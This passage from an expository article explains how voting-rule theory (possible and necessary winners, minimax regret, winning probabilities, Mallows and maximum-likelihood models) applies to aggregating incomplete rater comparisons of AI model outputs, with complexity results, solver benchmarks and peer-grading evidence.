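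Integer programming makes better use of the same idea. Raters who submitted the same report are interchangeable, so the program needs only one variable for each combination of a report and a completion. That variable counts the raters assigned to the combination. With four outputs and one comparison per rater, there are 12 possible reports with 12 completions each, giving 144 variables for any number of raters. With nine outputs, there are more than 13 million variables. Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable when an algorithm can solve it in a time that grows explosively with only one number, here the number of outputs.

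Lang's survey covers work on other parameters, including the number of raters and the number of unordered pairs. A profile with u unordered pairs in total has at most 2ᵘ completions, so the problem is easy when u is small. The four-pair result for Borda shows that a small number of unordered pairs per rater doesn't make the problem easy in general.

The general guarantee also requires that all votes count equally, so a developer who weights raters by reliability loses it. Xia and Conitzer report that when votes carry different weights, the possible-winner problem is NP-complete for Borda, veto, Copeland, maximin, instant runoff and plurality with runoff, even with a bounded number of outputs.

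The shape of the reports can help too, but it depends on the rule. Chakraborty and colleagues compile these results for possible winners, using the ballot types described earlier:

| Rule | Any partial order | Partitioned preferences | Only the top few ranked | Partial chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | P | P | P | P |
| 2-approval | NP-complete | P | P | NP-complete |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

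Computing the possible winners remains hard for every pure scoring rule other than plurality and veto, even when the votes are partial chains, which include single comparisons. But the hardness result allows chains of different lengths in one profile, so it doesn't by itself cover a dataset in which every chain has length two.

If all the raters have ranked the same outputs and new outputs then appear, deciding whether one of the original outputs can still win takes polynomial time for Borda but is NP-complete for Copeland and maximin. If some raters have ranked everything and others nothing, deciding whether an output is a possible winner means deciding whether the remaining raters could jointly make it win. This is NP-hard with two remaining raters under maximin and with one under ranked pairs.

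Assumptions about preferences can also make the winners easier to compute. In the spatial model of Imber and colleagues, each voter's position is known only within a range. For any fixed number of dimensions, an algorithm can list all of a voter's possible rankings in polynomial time, so necessary winners remain easy to compute for every positional scoring rule. In one dimension, possible winners can also be computed in polynomial time for every k-approval rule. In two dimensions, the spatial assumption no longer makes possible winners easier to compute when k ≥ 3.

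### How do solvers perform in practice?

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how often the worst case appears. In the 2021 version of their paper, they ran a faster implementation of Xia and Conitzer's algorithm for necessary winners and built a new procedure for possible winners, using plurality, 2-approval and Borda. The procedure has three phases:

1. It computes the highest score each candidate could reach. The candidate with the highest such score is certainly a possible winner. A candidate whose best score falls below the average of all candidates' scores can't win, and neither can one that some rival beats in every completion.
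2. For each candidate still in doubt, it tries to build a winning completion one ballot at a time. It places the candidate where it earns the most points and arranges the rest so as to hold back the current leaders.
3. If that fails, it hands the question to Gurobi, a commercial integer-programming solver. A yes-or-no variable records whether a given voter puts a given candidate in a given position. Constraints force each ballot to be a ranking that respects the voter's report, and force every rival's score to be no higher than the candidate's.

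The third phase is exact but large, with m² variables per voter, where m is the number of candidates. An election with 25 candidates and 10,000 voters needs 6.25 million variables, and the team found that such programs were often too big to load or too slow to solve. The main purpose of the first two phases is to avoid running the third.

Most of the test elections were synthetic. The team generated complete rankings scattered around three random reference rankings, then removed information to leave either partial chains or partitioned preferences. A third set came from a new random model that produces partial orders of many shapes. The team also used its dessert and travel data.

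| Task | Size | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary winners, all three rules | 100 candidates, up to 10,000 voters | 10 seconds or less |
| Necessary winners, Borda | 200 candidates, 10,000 voters | At most about 60 seconds |
| Possible winners, plurality | Up to 25 candidates and 10,000 voters | Mostly under 0.5 seconds |
| Possible winners, Borda, solver not needed | 25 candidates, up to 10,000 voters | Median 2.4 seconds, all under 53 seconds |
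| Possible winners, Borda, solver needed | 25 candidates, up to 10,000 voters | 6, 15 and 381 seconds; six more runs stopped at 2,000 seconds |
| Possible winners, all three rules, real data | 8 desserts or 24 travel categories | Under 23 seconds |

The two Borda rows for 25 candidates cover 75 elections. Nine of these needed the solver, and six didn't finish. Under 2-approval, 13 of 75 needed it, and all finished within 148 seconds. The real datasets never needed it. On average, the first two phases settled the status of more than 99% of candidates.

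In a further test with 10,000 elections of 10 candidates and 100 voters, 91.6% finished without the solver. The rest all had medium or high density (the share of pairs that voters had ordered). This makes sense because when voters have ordered few pairs, a winning completion is easy to build for almost any candidate. The hard cases arise when there are enough constraints to conflict with one another but too few to decide the outcome.

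The tests are limited evidence about preference data. In the synthetic partial chains, voters ranked between two and all of the candidates, so with 25 candidates the average chain included 13 or 14. These chains are much denser than one comparison per rater, though the density result suggests that sparser data would be easier to process. The team also discarded dessert raters whose choices formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because no ranking is consistent with a cycle. A developer would have to drop or repair such reports before running any of the methods.

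### What if only pairwise totals are available?

Some datasets record how often each output beat each other output but not which rater made which choice. *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2015) studies this form of the problem. A partial weighted tournament gives, for each pair of outputs, the number of raters known to prefer each one. These two numbers add up to at most n, the number of raters, and a completion assigns the missing votes so that the two numbers for each pair add up to exactly n. Borda, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs can all run on these pairwise totals.

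For most of the rules they considered, Aziz and colleagues found polynomial algorithms for both possible and necessary winners. The Borda rule shows why the problem becomes easier. Suppose a developer plans ten comparisons for each pair among A, B and C, and has these results so far:

| Pair | Votes so far | Votes to come |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 to 5 | 1 |
| A against C | 3 to 5 | 2 |
| B against C | 4 to 3 | 3 |

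A can finish with at most 10 votes, by getting all three of its remaining votes. B then has 9 and C has 8, with three votes left between them. If one goes to B and two go to C, all three outputs finish on 10, so A is still a possible winner. If B instead wins the next two comparisons with C, B has 11 and A can no longer win.

With more outputs, we must check whether the remaining votes can be distributed without pushing any rival above A's total. This is a network-flow problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. No rater's ranking has to be consistent across pairs, so the interlocking choices that the Borda proof relies on don't arise.

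That freedom can lead to errors if the same raters judge several pairs. *Winner determination in voting trees with incomplete preferences and weighted votes* (Lang, Pini and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with one voter who has reported only that A beats B. If C beats A and B beats C, B can win a knockout tournament in which A meets C first. But no ranking contains all three results, so B cannot win under any ranking that fits the report. Working from the majority results alone can therefore add false possible winners and miss true necessary winners.

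The three-rater Borda example shows the same loss. After rater 3 placed D below A, the full reports made A the necessary unique winner. The pairwise totals still allow B to tie, because they don't record that the two missing votes B would need come from the same rater.

Using only the totals can miss a necessary winner or keep an output that the full rankings would rule out, but it never rules out a possible winner or wrongly identifies a necessary one. Lang and colleagues therefore use the totals to compute bounds quickly where the exact problem is intractable.

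One such rule is the Schwartz rule, also called the top cycle, which elects every output that can reach each of the others through a chain of majority wins. Contet and colleagues prove that an output has certainly lost under this rule exactly when there is a group of other outputs in which every member has already beaten every output outside the group. A simple search for this group starts with a set containing only the output in question and keeps adding any output that has not yet beaten everything in the set. If the search stops before adding every output, the remaining ones form the group.

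The totals contain all the relevant constraints if every vote comes from a different rater and the developer wants to predict the result of the planned comparisons, because no ranking then links one vote to another. If the developer instead wants to find what all the raters would choose after seeing every output, each rater has an unseen ranking, and the totals give only the one-sided test.

### Where does the worst case matter for preference data?

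The datasets described earlier have between two and nine outputs per prompt and usually count raters equally. Under those conditions, both problems are polynomial for any rule that is easy to run. With four outputs, the 144-variable program covers any number of single comparisons. With nine, there are 362,880 rankings, so the theoretical guarantee is of little practical use. But Chakraborty and colleagues' program needs only 81 variables per rater, and their tests with 10 candidates rarely needed the solver. For a single prompt, the computation is comparatively easy, and the main obstacle is that the reports leave almost every output a possible winner.

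Worst-case hardness matters when there are many outputs. A developer might sample hundreds of outputs for one prompt, or treat whole models as the alternatives, as Arena does. The Arena log has 106 fixed-version models. Necessary Borda winners took seconds to compute in that range, but the team stopped testing possible winners at 25 candidates. Arena seldom has votes from the same rater on different pairs of models, so pairwise totals are the more natural input there, and they allow polynomial-time algorithms.

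Fine-tuning uses the scores of all the outputs, so a developer may also want to know how high or low a given output could finish. Imber and Kimelfeld (2020) prove in *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* that finding an output's best or worst possible rank is NP-hard for every positional scoring rule, including plurality and veto. Their proof for the best rank starts from a network of points and lines. Each point becomes an output, and each line becomes a group of raters who must favour one of its two endpoints. Every endpoint they favour moves ahead of the given output. The given output's best rank therefore determines the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line, which is NP-hard to compute.

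Under Borda, plurality or veto, deciding whether an output could fall below kth place takes polynomial time for any fixed k, although the exponent grows with k. A developer with a large set of outputs could therefore check whether one is certain to stay in the top three, even if computing its exact worst rank would take too long. Under maximin, the check takes polynomial time for first place but is NP-hard for every place after it.

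## Which voting rules can be computed if no rater sees more than a few outputs?

The tests for possible and necessary winners take a fixed group of raters and allow any completion of their rankings. Suppose instead that a developer can recruit any number of raters at random from a large population, but each rater reads at most t of the m outputs. With enough raters, sampling error becomes negligible, and the developer can learn what share of the population holds each ranking of any t outputs. Whether those shares determine the winner depends on the voting rule. For some rules t = 2 is enough, but for others even t = m − 1 is not.

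### Pairs are enough for Borda but not for plurality

Averaged over the population, the Borda points A earns against B equal the share of people who prefer A to B. A's average Borda score is therefore a sum of win rates:

Borda(A) = P(A over B) + P(A over C) + P(A over D) + …

An output's Borda score is a sum of terms, one for each comparison with another output. Each term needs only raters who have seen that pair, and different raters can supply different terms. Borda, the rule that idealised Bradley–Terry training follows, can therefore be computed even if each rater sees only two outputs, as can the other rules that use only pairwise totals.

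Plurality is different. Consider three populations, each split evenly between two rankings:

| Population | Rankings | First choice of half the people each | Nobody's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC and CBA | A and C | B |
| 2 | BAC and CAB | B and C | A |
| 3 | ACB and BCA | A and B | C |

Every pairwise win rate is 50% in all three populations. A developer who collected a million comparisons from each would therefore get the same data, even though B is nobody's first choice in population 1 and the first choice of half the people in population 2.

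If only populations 1 and 2 were possible, the developer could safely pick C, which ties for first place in both. No output is a safe choice once the populations can be mixed. An equal mixture of 1 and 3 gives A half of the first choices and the others a quarter each. Mixing 2 and 3 does the same for B, and mixing 1 and 2 does it for C. Every pairwise win rate is still 50% in all three mixtures, but each mixture has a different sole winner. Any method that chooses from pairwise data, even a random one, therefore picks the winner at most a third of the time in at least one mixture.

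### Do larger ballots help?

Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, proved that plurality has this problem for every ballot size below m. Their proof starts from a population in which every rater ranks A and B next to each other. A fair coin decides whether each of the other outputs goes above or below the pair, and the outputs on each side are in random order. A is ahead of B if the number of outputs above the pair is even, and B is ahead of A if it is odd. Since zero is even, A comes first whenever nothing is above the pair, which has probability 1/2^(m−2), and B never comes first.

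Suppose a ballot omits one output. If that output is A or B, the ballot can't show their order. If it is one of the others, it is equally likely to be above or below the pair, whatever the rest of the ballot looks like. The number of outputs above the pair is then as likely to be odd as even, so A and B appear in each order equally often. Swapping A and B throughout the population would therefore produce exactly the same ballots, even though B would now have the first-place rankings instead of A.

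Shuffling the names of the outputs turns this pair of populations into m populations with identical ballots, each with a different sole winner. So no procedure can find the plurality winner with a probability above 1/m in all of them. With four outputs and three on each ballot, the winner has 31% of first choices and each rival has 23%, but the ballots look as if everyone had ranked at random.

Instant runoff can't be computed either. The proof arranges the outputs in a circle. Most voters rank last the output that follows their first choice around the circle, and each output gets the same number of first places from these voters. The small group of remaining voters contains the hidden pattern, which determines which output has the fewest first places and drops out. Its supporters' votes then go to every output except the next one in the circle, which they ranked last, so that one drops out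 next. The eliminations continue around the circle, so the survivor depends on which output dropped out first, which can't be determined from ballots with fewer than m outputs.

### Which scoring rules are left?

With ballots of size t, a developer can count how often an output comes first, second and so on among the t outputs shown. Suppose an output is in position j of a rater's full ranking. It comes kth in

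C(j − 1, k − 1) · C(m − j, t − k)

of the possible sets of t outputs, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The set must include k − 1 of the outputs above it and t − k of those below. For each k from 1 to t, this formula gives a list of points for positions 1 to m. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz prove that the computable scoring rules are exactly the weighted sums of these t lists. For any other scoring rule, the best possible guarantee is again 1/m.

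The formula is a polynomial of degree t − 1 in the position j, so the result can be stated more simply. Ballots of t outputs are enough exactly when a rule's points are a polynomial of degree at most t − 1 in j. Ballots of two allow only equal steps between positions, so they can compute Borda or its reverse. Ballots of three also allow points that are quadratic in j. Plurality, veto and k-approval each have one sudden drop in points, which requires degree m − 1, so they need complete rankings.

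To show that no other rules work, the proof applies the even-or-odd pattern to t + 1 outputs and inserts it at each of the m − t possible positions in a fixed order of the remaining outputs. A computable rule must give A and B equal scores in every case. These m − t independent conditions on a list of m numbers leave a space of t dimensions, which the t lists already span.

Suppose raters choose the best of four outputs drawn at random from nine. Counting their choices amounts to a scoring rule that gives 56 points for first place in the full ranking, 35 for second, then 20, 10, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0. An output that everyone ranks second among the nine would score 62.5% as much as one that everyone ranks first, whereas under plurality it would score nothing.

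Leaving just one output off each ballot may lose little information. With nine outputs and eight on each ballot, any undetectable change in an output's share of first places comes with a change 70 times as large in its share of fifth places. Since no share can change by more than 1, the ballots determine the share of first places to within a range of 1/70. With three outputs and two on each ballot, the same calculation gives a range of 1/2, which is how much B's share of first places differs between populations 1 and 2.

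### How many different sets must raters see?

Even when a rule is computable, the developer may need to show raters many different sets of outputs. For a scoring rule that requires ballots of size t*, Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz prove that a deterministic method can always identify the winner only if each group of t* outputs appears together on some ballot. For Borda, t* is two, so the ballots must cover all 5,565 pairs of the Arena log's 106 fixed-version models. A ballot of four models covers six pairs, so the developer would need at least 928 different ballots, each ranked by many raters.

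Choosing the sets at random doesn't remove the problem. If a method covers a fraction δ of the groups, its worst-case chance of success is at most δ + 1/m. For Borda with three outputs, this chance is exactly 1/3 after learning one win rate, which is no better than guessing, and exactly 1/2 after learning two.

Finding a Condorcet winner requires comparing far fewer pairs, because one defeat rules an output out. A method Procaccia published in 2008 runs a knockout tournament and then compares the survivor with every output it hasn't met. For m outputs, this takes at most 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2 pairs, or 204 for 106 models. If the survivor loses any of these comparisons, there is no Condorcet winner. The developer has to choose each round of comparisons after seeing the results of the previous round.

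### What happens with a limited number of raters?

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows the population's shares exactly. In *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, Bentert and Skowron simulated elections with 50 candidates and between 10 and 1,000 voters. Each voter ranked either 2, 5 or 8 randomly chosen candidates or their own top 2, 5 or 8. The full rankings came from four random models, with 500 runs for each setting. Success was measured as the chosen candidate's true score divided by the best candidate's score.

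For Borda, a few hundred voters who each compared two random candidates were usually enough for a high ratio. Random ballots clearly beat top-choice ballots when the rankings had structure, for instance when voters and candidates had positions on a line, but top-choice ballots did better when there was little or no structure. For maximin, random ballots gave good results only with about eight candidates per ballot and around a thousand voters.

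The difference between the rules makes sense because Borda pools all of a candidate's comparisons, while maximin depends on its single worst contest. With 50 candidates there are 1,225 pairs, so a thousand voters who each compare one pair provide less than one vote per pair on average. If they each rank eight candidates, they provide about 23 votes per pair.

However, a high ratio doesn't mean that the method found the winner. When rankings are completely random, all the candidates have similar Borda scores, so almost any choice has a high ratio. Each of 50 candidates also appears in only about 40 of a thousand comparisons, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of 8 percentage points.

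Bentert and Skowron's worked example underestimates the number of voters needed. They calculate that, with 21 candidates and voters who each compare one pair, 72,000 voters are enough to estimate the winner's Borda score within 1%, with a failure probability below 0.001. But each candidate would then appear in about 6,900 comparisons, so a win rate of one half would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, which already exceeds the half point that a 1% error allows. Achieving that precision with that failure probability would take about 1.1 million voters.

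Top-choice ballots have weak guarantees. When voters rank their top ℓ of m candidates, the ballots secure only about ℓ/m of the best Borda score in the worst case, or roughly a sixth for the top eight of 50. For maximin, no deterministic method can guarantee more than 1/(m − ℓ) of the best score. Voters also have to know the whole field to name their favourites, and some other ways of asking for part of a ranking share this requirement. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026), voters reveal their rankings from the top, one candidate at a time, until the winner is certain. In *Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026), voters sort a set into better and worse groups. In the paper's simulations, repeatedly splitting the set approximated the group of candidates with the highest Borda scores with less effort than other questions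 did. A rater who has read only four of fifty outputs can't answer the first question in either design.

### Evidence from peer grading

Large online courses have a similar problem when students grade each other, because no student can read every paper. In *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014) gave each student a bundle of k papers to rank, with each paper in exactly k bundles. They assumed that the papers have one correct order and measured the share of pairs that the combined ranking puts in that order, which would be 50% with random guessing.

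Recovering the whole order with certainty requires every pair of papers to share a bundle. If two neighbours in the true order never do, swapping them changes no student's ranking. Each paper shares a bundle with at most k(k − 1) others, so a course with 1,000 students would need bundles of at least 33 papers.

Recovering most of the order is much easier. The team added up each paper's Borda points from the bundles it appeared in. If students make no mistakes and no two papers share more than one bundle, the expected share of pairs in the wrong order is at most a constant divided by k, however many students take the course. The constant in the proof is about 49, so the guarantee is empty for practical bundle sizes. The case for small bundles rests on simulations with about 1,000 students:

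| Papers per student | Correct pairs, random bundles | Correct pairs, closed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.3% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 84.3% |
| 12 | 96.3% | 87.3% |

In the closed groups, k students all rank the same k papers, so nobody compares papers from different groups. The amount of grading is the same as with random bundles, but a good paper in a strong group gets a low score. With random bundles, each paper is compared with a more varied set of papers, so its average rank is a better guide to its overall rank.

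The team also simulated students who make mistakes. In the noisiest setting, each student's chance of judging a pair correctly was between 50% and 100%. With bundles of eight, Borda still got 88.3% of pairs right. Another method copies students' comparisons one ballot at a time and skips any that contradict earlier ones. Its accuracy fell from 97.2% with perfect graders to 74.0%.

In *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016) asked 136 students on a computational complexity course to rank six invented exam papers each, written so that each bundle had a clear correct order. The students put the best paper first only 46% of the time. In simulations of 10,000 students with this pattern of errors, Borda ordered 79.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 92.0% for graders who made no errors. They also computed the best rule in a broad class that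 can use the full set of places each paper received. Borda was at most 0.55 percentage points behind the best rule with the realistic errors, and it is the best rule in the class with perfect graders.

Many of the mistakes concern papers of similar quality. Ignoring pairs less than 5% of the ranking apart raised Borda's accuracy with perfect graders from 92.0% to 95.5%. This helps explain how small bundles can work so well for an approximate ranking, which can get close papers wrong, even though Borda needs every pair in the worst case to be sure of the exact winner.

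The results apply best to preference data in which raters broadly agree and their differences come from error. If raters hold opposed values, there is no correct order to recover. Borda then estimates the population's average win rates, and populations 1 and 2 show how much information those averages can leave out.

### Choosing a set that represents the raters

When people disagree, a developer may want several outputs that together represent the population. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) study this problem for Polis, an online platform where participants write comments and vote to agree or disagree with other people's. In a Taiwanese discussion about ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments, and each voted on about 11 on average.

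Choosing the comments with the most approval can leave out a large minority. If 51% of people approve one group of comments and 49% approve another, all the selected comments may come from the first group. The team therefore uses a condition called justified representation. If the developer selects k comments, then in any group of at least 1/k of the voters who all approve the same comment, at least one voter must approve a selected comment.

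Approval rates for single comments aren't enough to meet this condition. Suppose k = 2, half the people approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3, so all three have 50% approval. The selection has to include comment 1, because half the population approves neither 2 nor 3. But comment 1 can't be identified without voters who see at least two of the three comments. Without such voters, a random choice of two of these comments includes comment 1 only two thirds of the time.

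If the platform fixes in advance which comments each voter will see, it has to cover a large share of all pairs to be likely to catch these three, so the number of ballots grows with m². When k = 6, the number grows with m³ in a similar example with seven comments, because the comments differ only in how approvals overlap among groups of three. For larger selections, the team found examples that require at least on the order of m¹¹ ballots. With 197 comments, that is about 10²⁵ ballots before any constant factor.

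An adaptive method avoids this by using earlier votes to decide what later voters see. It selects comments to raise a score to which each voter contributes 1 if they approve one selected comment, 1 + 1/2 if they approve two, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 if they approve three, and so on. Selecting a comment that a voter approves therefore adds most to the score when that voter doesn't yet have one.

1. Start with any k comments.
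2. Show each new voter the current selection and some of the other comments, until every comment has had enough votes.
3. Find the outside comment that would add most to the average score per voter.
4. If it would add at least 1/k, swap it in for the selected comment whose removal leaves the highest score, and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In the example with three comments, suppose the method starts with comments 2 and 3. Adding comment 1 would give half the voters their first approved comment and raise the average by 1/2, which meets the threshold, so comment 1 replaces either 2 or 3. Adding the replaced comment back would raise the average by only 1/4, so the method stops.

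The method only has to learn how each comment overlaps with the current selection, so the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments, m. But the constants are so large that for 197 comments, a selection of five, 20 votes per person and a 95% chance of success, the proved bound is more than four billion voters.

The practical case therefore depends on experiments, which used 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters. Selecting 5, 7 or 10 comments from each dataset gave 39 problems. Each simulated voter judged 20 comments. The basic method often missed the target because there were too few voters. A refined version, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, reached the target in 83% of runs. Selecting the most approved comments missed it in 38%, even with access to every vote.

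Most of the original votes were missing, so the team filled them in with a statistical model before the test. Real voters may be less regular than the model's predictions. The team also removed comments with more than 60% approval, which made the problems harder.

A test on Reddit combined votes from a politics forum and a conservative forum, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. When the ten most approved comments were selected, about a quarter of the voters had approved at most one of them. With full information, the score-based method reduced this share to less than a tenth, and the refined version came close to that with 20 votes per person.

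Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021), in *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*, study the case where no more votes will arrive. They ask how hard it is to compute whether a given selection possibly or necessarily does either of two things: win, or meet a condition such as justified representation.

A developer would need approval labels to use either approach on model outputs. They could get these labels by applying a cut-off to scores, but not from comparisons. The adaptive method also requires control over what each rater sees next, and its guarantee doesn't cover outputs that appear too late for enough raters to judge them.

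## Which output should be chosen when several could still win?

In the example with 102 raters and one comparison each, all four outputs are possible winners. To choose one now, a developer has to assume something about the missing judgments. Minimax regret allows any completion of the rankings and guards against the worst one. Choosing by winning probability requires a distribution over completions. Statistical methods treat the reports as evidence about a ranking that raters share, or about what each rater would have said. Each approach can lead to A, though with very different confidence, and a badly chosen distribution leads to B.

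### Minimax regret

Lu and Boutilier brought minimax regret into voting in 2011, and Lu (2015), in *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences*, develops it at length. Write s(x, v) for the score of output x in completion v. The method has three steps:

1. The pairwise maximum regret of x against a rival w is the largest value of s(w, v) − s(x, v) over all completions v.
2. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise maximum regret against any rival. It is the most that x could fall short of the true winner.
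3. The minimax choice is the output with the smallest maximum regret.

For the Borda rule, step 1 is the rater-by-rater worst case that the test for necessary winners already uses. Take A against B. The 17 raters who preferred A to B each put B at least one point behind. The 34 who preferred A to C or D can each put B two points ahead, and the 51 who never saw A can each put B three points ahead. The sum is −17 + 68 + 153 = 204. The same calculation for every pair gives this table:

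| Output chosen | Regret against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 204 | 187 | 170 | 204 |
| B | 272 | – | 204 | 187 | 272 |
| C | 289 | 272 | – | 204 | 289 |
| D | 306 | 289 | 272 | – | 306 |

A is the minimax choice, but the guarantee is weak because A could still trail the true winner by two points per rater, when the largest possible gap is three. D's figure of 306 is that three-point gap summed over all 102 raters.

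If the smallest maximum regret is zero, the chosen output is a necessary winner. Computing maximum regret is therefore at least as hard as recognising necessary winners, so no fast general method exists for Copeland, ranked pairs or instant runoff unless P equals NP. Lu gives polynomial-time algorithms for positional scoring rules, maximin and Bucklin.

The minimax choice may be an output that cannot win. Lu shows this with a profile under 2-approval, which gives a point to each rater's top two. In its smallest version, five raters judge five outputs:

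- Rater 1 puts A first and B second.
- Rater 2 puts C first and B second.
- Raters 3, 4 and 5 each rank A above D above B, and C above E, and report nothing else.

B always scores 2, since A and D keep it out of the top two for the last three raters. Each of those raters must put A or C first, so A or C gets at least two more points and finishes with at least 3, which means B never wins. But no rival can score more than 4, so B is never more than two points behind. A could finish three points behind, with 1 point to C's 4, if the last three raters all have C and E on top. C could also finish three points behind, and D and E could each finish four behind.

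The earlier three-rater Borda example is similar. A could tie with either rival but never with both at once, and its maximum regret is 1, the same as that of the two outputs that can win.

Lu doesn't regard this as a flaw, and suggests that anyone who insists on a possible winner should take the one with the smallest maximum regret. The argument is convincing if scores measure how good an output is for the raters, because a dependable second place may then be worth more than an uncertain chance of first. But regret depends on that choice of score. If the winner scored 1 and every other output 0, every output would have a maximum regret of 1 unless there was a necessary winner, and the method could not choose between them.

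### How often does each output win?

A possible winner may win in nearly every completion or in only one. In *Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination*, Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski (2010) define an output's winning probability as the share of completions in which it wins. This assumes that all full rankings consistent with a rater's report are equally likely, which they call the best guess when nothing else is known.

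In the running example, A has the highest Borda total in about 96% of the 12¹⁰² completions, according to a normal approximation. B wins nearly all the rest. The completion in which D wins easily still counts, but completions like it are extremely rare.

Counting exactly how many completions of the rankings make a candidate win is hard even where finding possible winners is easy. It is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, even under plurality with at most one unordered pair per rater. The proof starts from the problem of matching workers to an equal number of jobs, given a list of which worker can do which job. Each entry on the list becomes a rater who puts either that worker or that job first. Other raters, with complete rankings, set the starting scores so that a given candidate wins only if each job gains at most one first place and each worker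 loses at least one. Because there are as many jobs as workers, exactly one rater per worker must then put the job first, and each of these raters must have a different job. The number of winning completions therefore equals the number of ways to give every worker a different job, which is #P-hard to compute.

How hard it is to count exactly depends on the ballots and the number of outputs. If some raters have ranked everything and others nothing, Bachrach and colleagues count exactly in polynomial time for plurality, veto and k-approval with a fixed k. With four outputs, a program can also count exactly for Borda by adding one rater at a time and keeping only the running totals.

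Sampling avoids the problem for any rule whose winner is easy to compute. If a rater compared only two outputs, a program shuffles all the outputs and swaps those two if they come out in the wrong order. After doing this for every rater, it records which output wins, then repeats the process. The number of draws needed is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the permitted error in an output's estimated chance of winning and δ is the chance of exceeding that error. An error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence takes 18,445 draws, however many raters there are.

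This guarantee is of little use for rare events. If an output never wins in the sample, its probability of winning could be zero or one in a million. Kenig and Kimelfeld (2019), in *Approximate Inference of Outcomes in Probabilistic Elections*, point out that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can keep the error small relative to the winning probability, because deciding whether that probability is above zero is already NP-complete. They do find such a method for the probability of losing under positional scoring rules. A developer could use it to tell whether the favourite's risk of losing is one in a thousand or one in a million.

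### Expected scores

A developer could also choose the output with the highest average score over all completions. Ping and Stoyanovich (2023) prove in *Most Expected Winner* that this output also has the lowest average regret, where regret is the best score in a completion minus the chosen output's score. The average best score is the same whichever output the developer chooses, so a higher average score for the chosen output always means lower average regret. This rule is therefore like minimax regret, but it minimizes the average regret over completions instead of the largest.

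The candidate with the highest expected score can differ from the one most likely to win. In one of Ping and Stoyanovich's examples, two voters choose by plurality. Voter 1 ranks a first with probability 0.7 and b first with probability 0.3. Voter 2 is equally likely to rank b or c first. Candidate a wins or ties with probability 0.7, compared with 0.65 for b, but b has the higher expected score, 0.8 compared with 0.7 for a.

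Expected scores are easy to compute when each rater compares only two outputs, because they can be summed across raters. With four outputs, the winner of a comparison is first, second or third in the rater's full ranking with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so it earns 7/3 Borda points on average. The loser averages 2/3, and an output the rater never saw averages 3/2. The expected totals are 195.5 for A, 167.2 for B, 138.8 for C and 110.5 for D.

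These averages show that uniform completion can unfairly favor outputs that the developer shows more often. Each win adds 5/6 of a point to an output's expected total and each loss subtracts 5/6, so the ranking depends only on wins minus losses. An output that won 60 of 100 comparisons would rank above one that won all 15 of its own.

Uniform completion also makes little use of other raters' rankings. All 17 raters who compared A and D preferred A, yet under uniform completion the expected number who prefer A to D is only about 71 of the 102. If those 17 were a random sample, this is far too low.

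### What if some rankings are more likely than others?

Ping and Stoyanovich doubt that all completions are equally likely in practice. They give each rater a prior distribution over full rankings, perhaps from historical data, and remove the rankings that contradict the rater's report. The remaining rankings keep their relative probabilities. Hazon, Aumann and colleagues also compute winning probabilities from imperfect information about the votes in *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty* (2012).

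A common prior is the Mallows model. It has a reference ranking and a number φ between 0 and 1, and a ranking's probability is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the reference. All rankings are equally likely when φ = 1, and the probability concentrates on rankings close to the reference as φ falls.

Suppose a developer's earlier data suggest the reference ranking B, A, C, D with φ = 0.5. With this prior, B's expected lead over A across the 102 reports is about 13 points, whereas A led by 28 under uniform completion. If φ is close to zero, every rater who did not report A over B gets the ranking B, A, C, D, and B wins by 289 to 221.

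This choice of B is hard to defend if the developer assigned the pairs at random. With φ = 0.5, the prior implies that two thirds of raters prefer B to A, so 17 random raters would all prefer A only about once in 129 million draws. The reports are strong evidence against the prior, but the calculation uses each report to adjust only that rater's distribution, and still assumes that each of the other 85 raters probably prefers B. The developer therefore needs to use the reports to help set the reference ranking and φ, in addition to choosing a realistic family of rankings.

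### Inferring a common ranking

Maximum likelihood chooses the ranking that would make the raters' reports most probable. In the simplest model, the outputs have one true order, and each comparison independently agrees with it with the same probability, above one half. The most likely order is then the one that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which is also the Kemeny rule's criterion. Xia and Conitzer, in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach towards Aggregating Partial Orders*, study a wider class of models in which each pair's comparison, or the absence of one, is an independent draw. The resulting rules generalise both Kemeny and Borda.

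This method works with incomplete rankings. If the chance that a comparison is missing doesn't depend on the true order, the missing pairs affect every candidate order equally. In the running example, the order A, B, C, D agrees with all 102 reports, while B, A, C, D contradicts 17. If p is 0.6, the first order is (0.6/0.4)¹⁷, or about 985, times as likely as the second. If p is 0.51, it is only about twice as likely, so the developer's confidence in the first order depends heavily on how reliable they believe the raters are.

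The model also treats disagreement as error. If 40% of people sincerely prefer B to A, more data will only raise the estimated probability that they are mistaken.

### Predicting each rater's judgments

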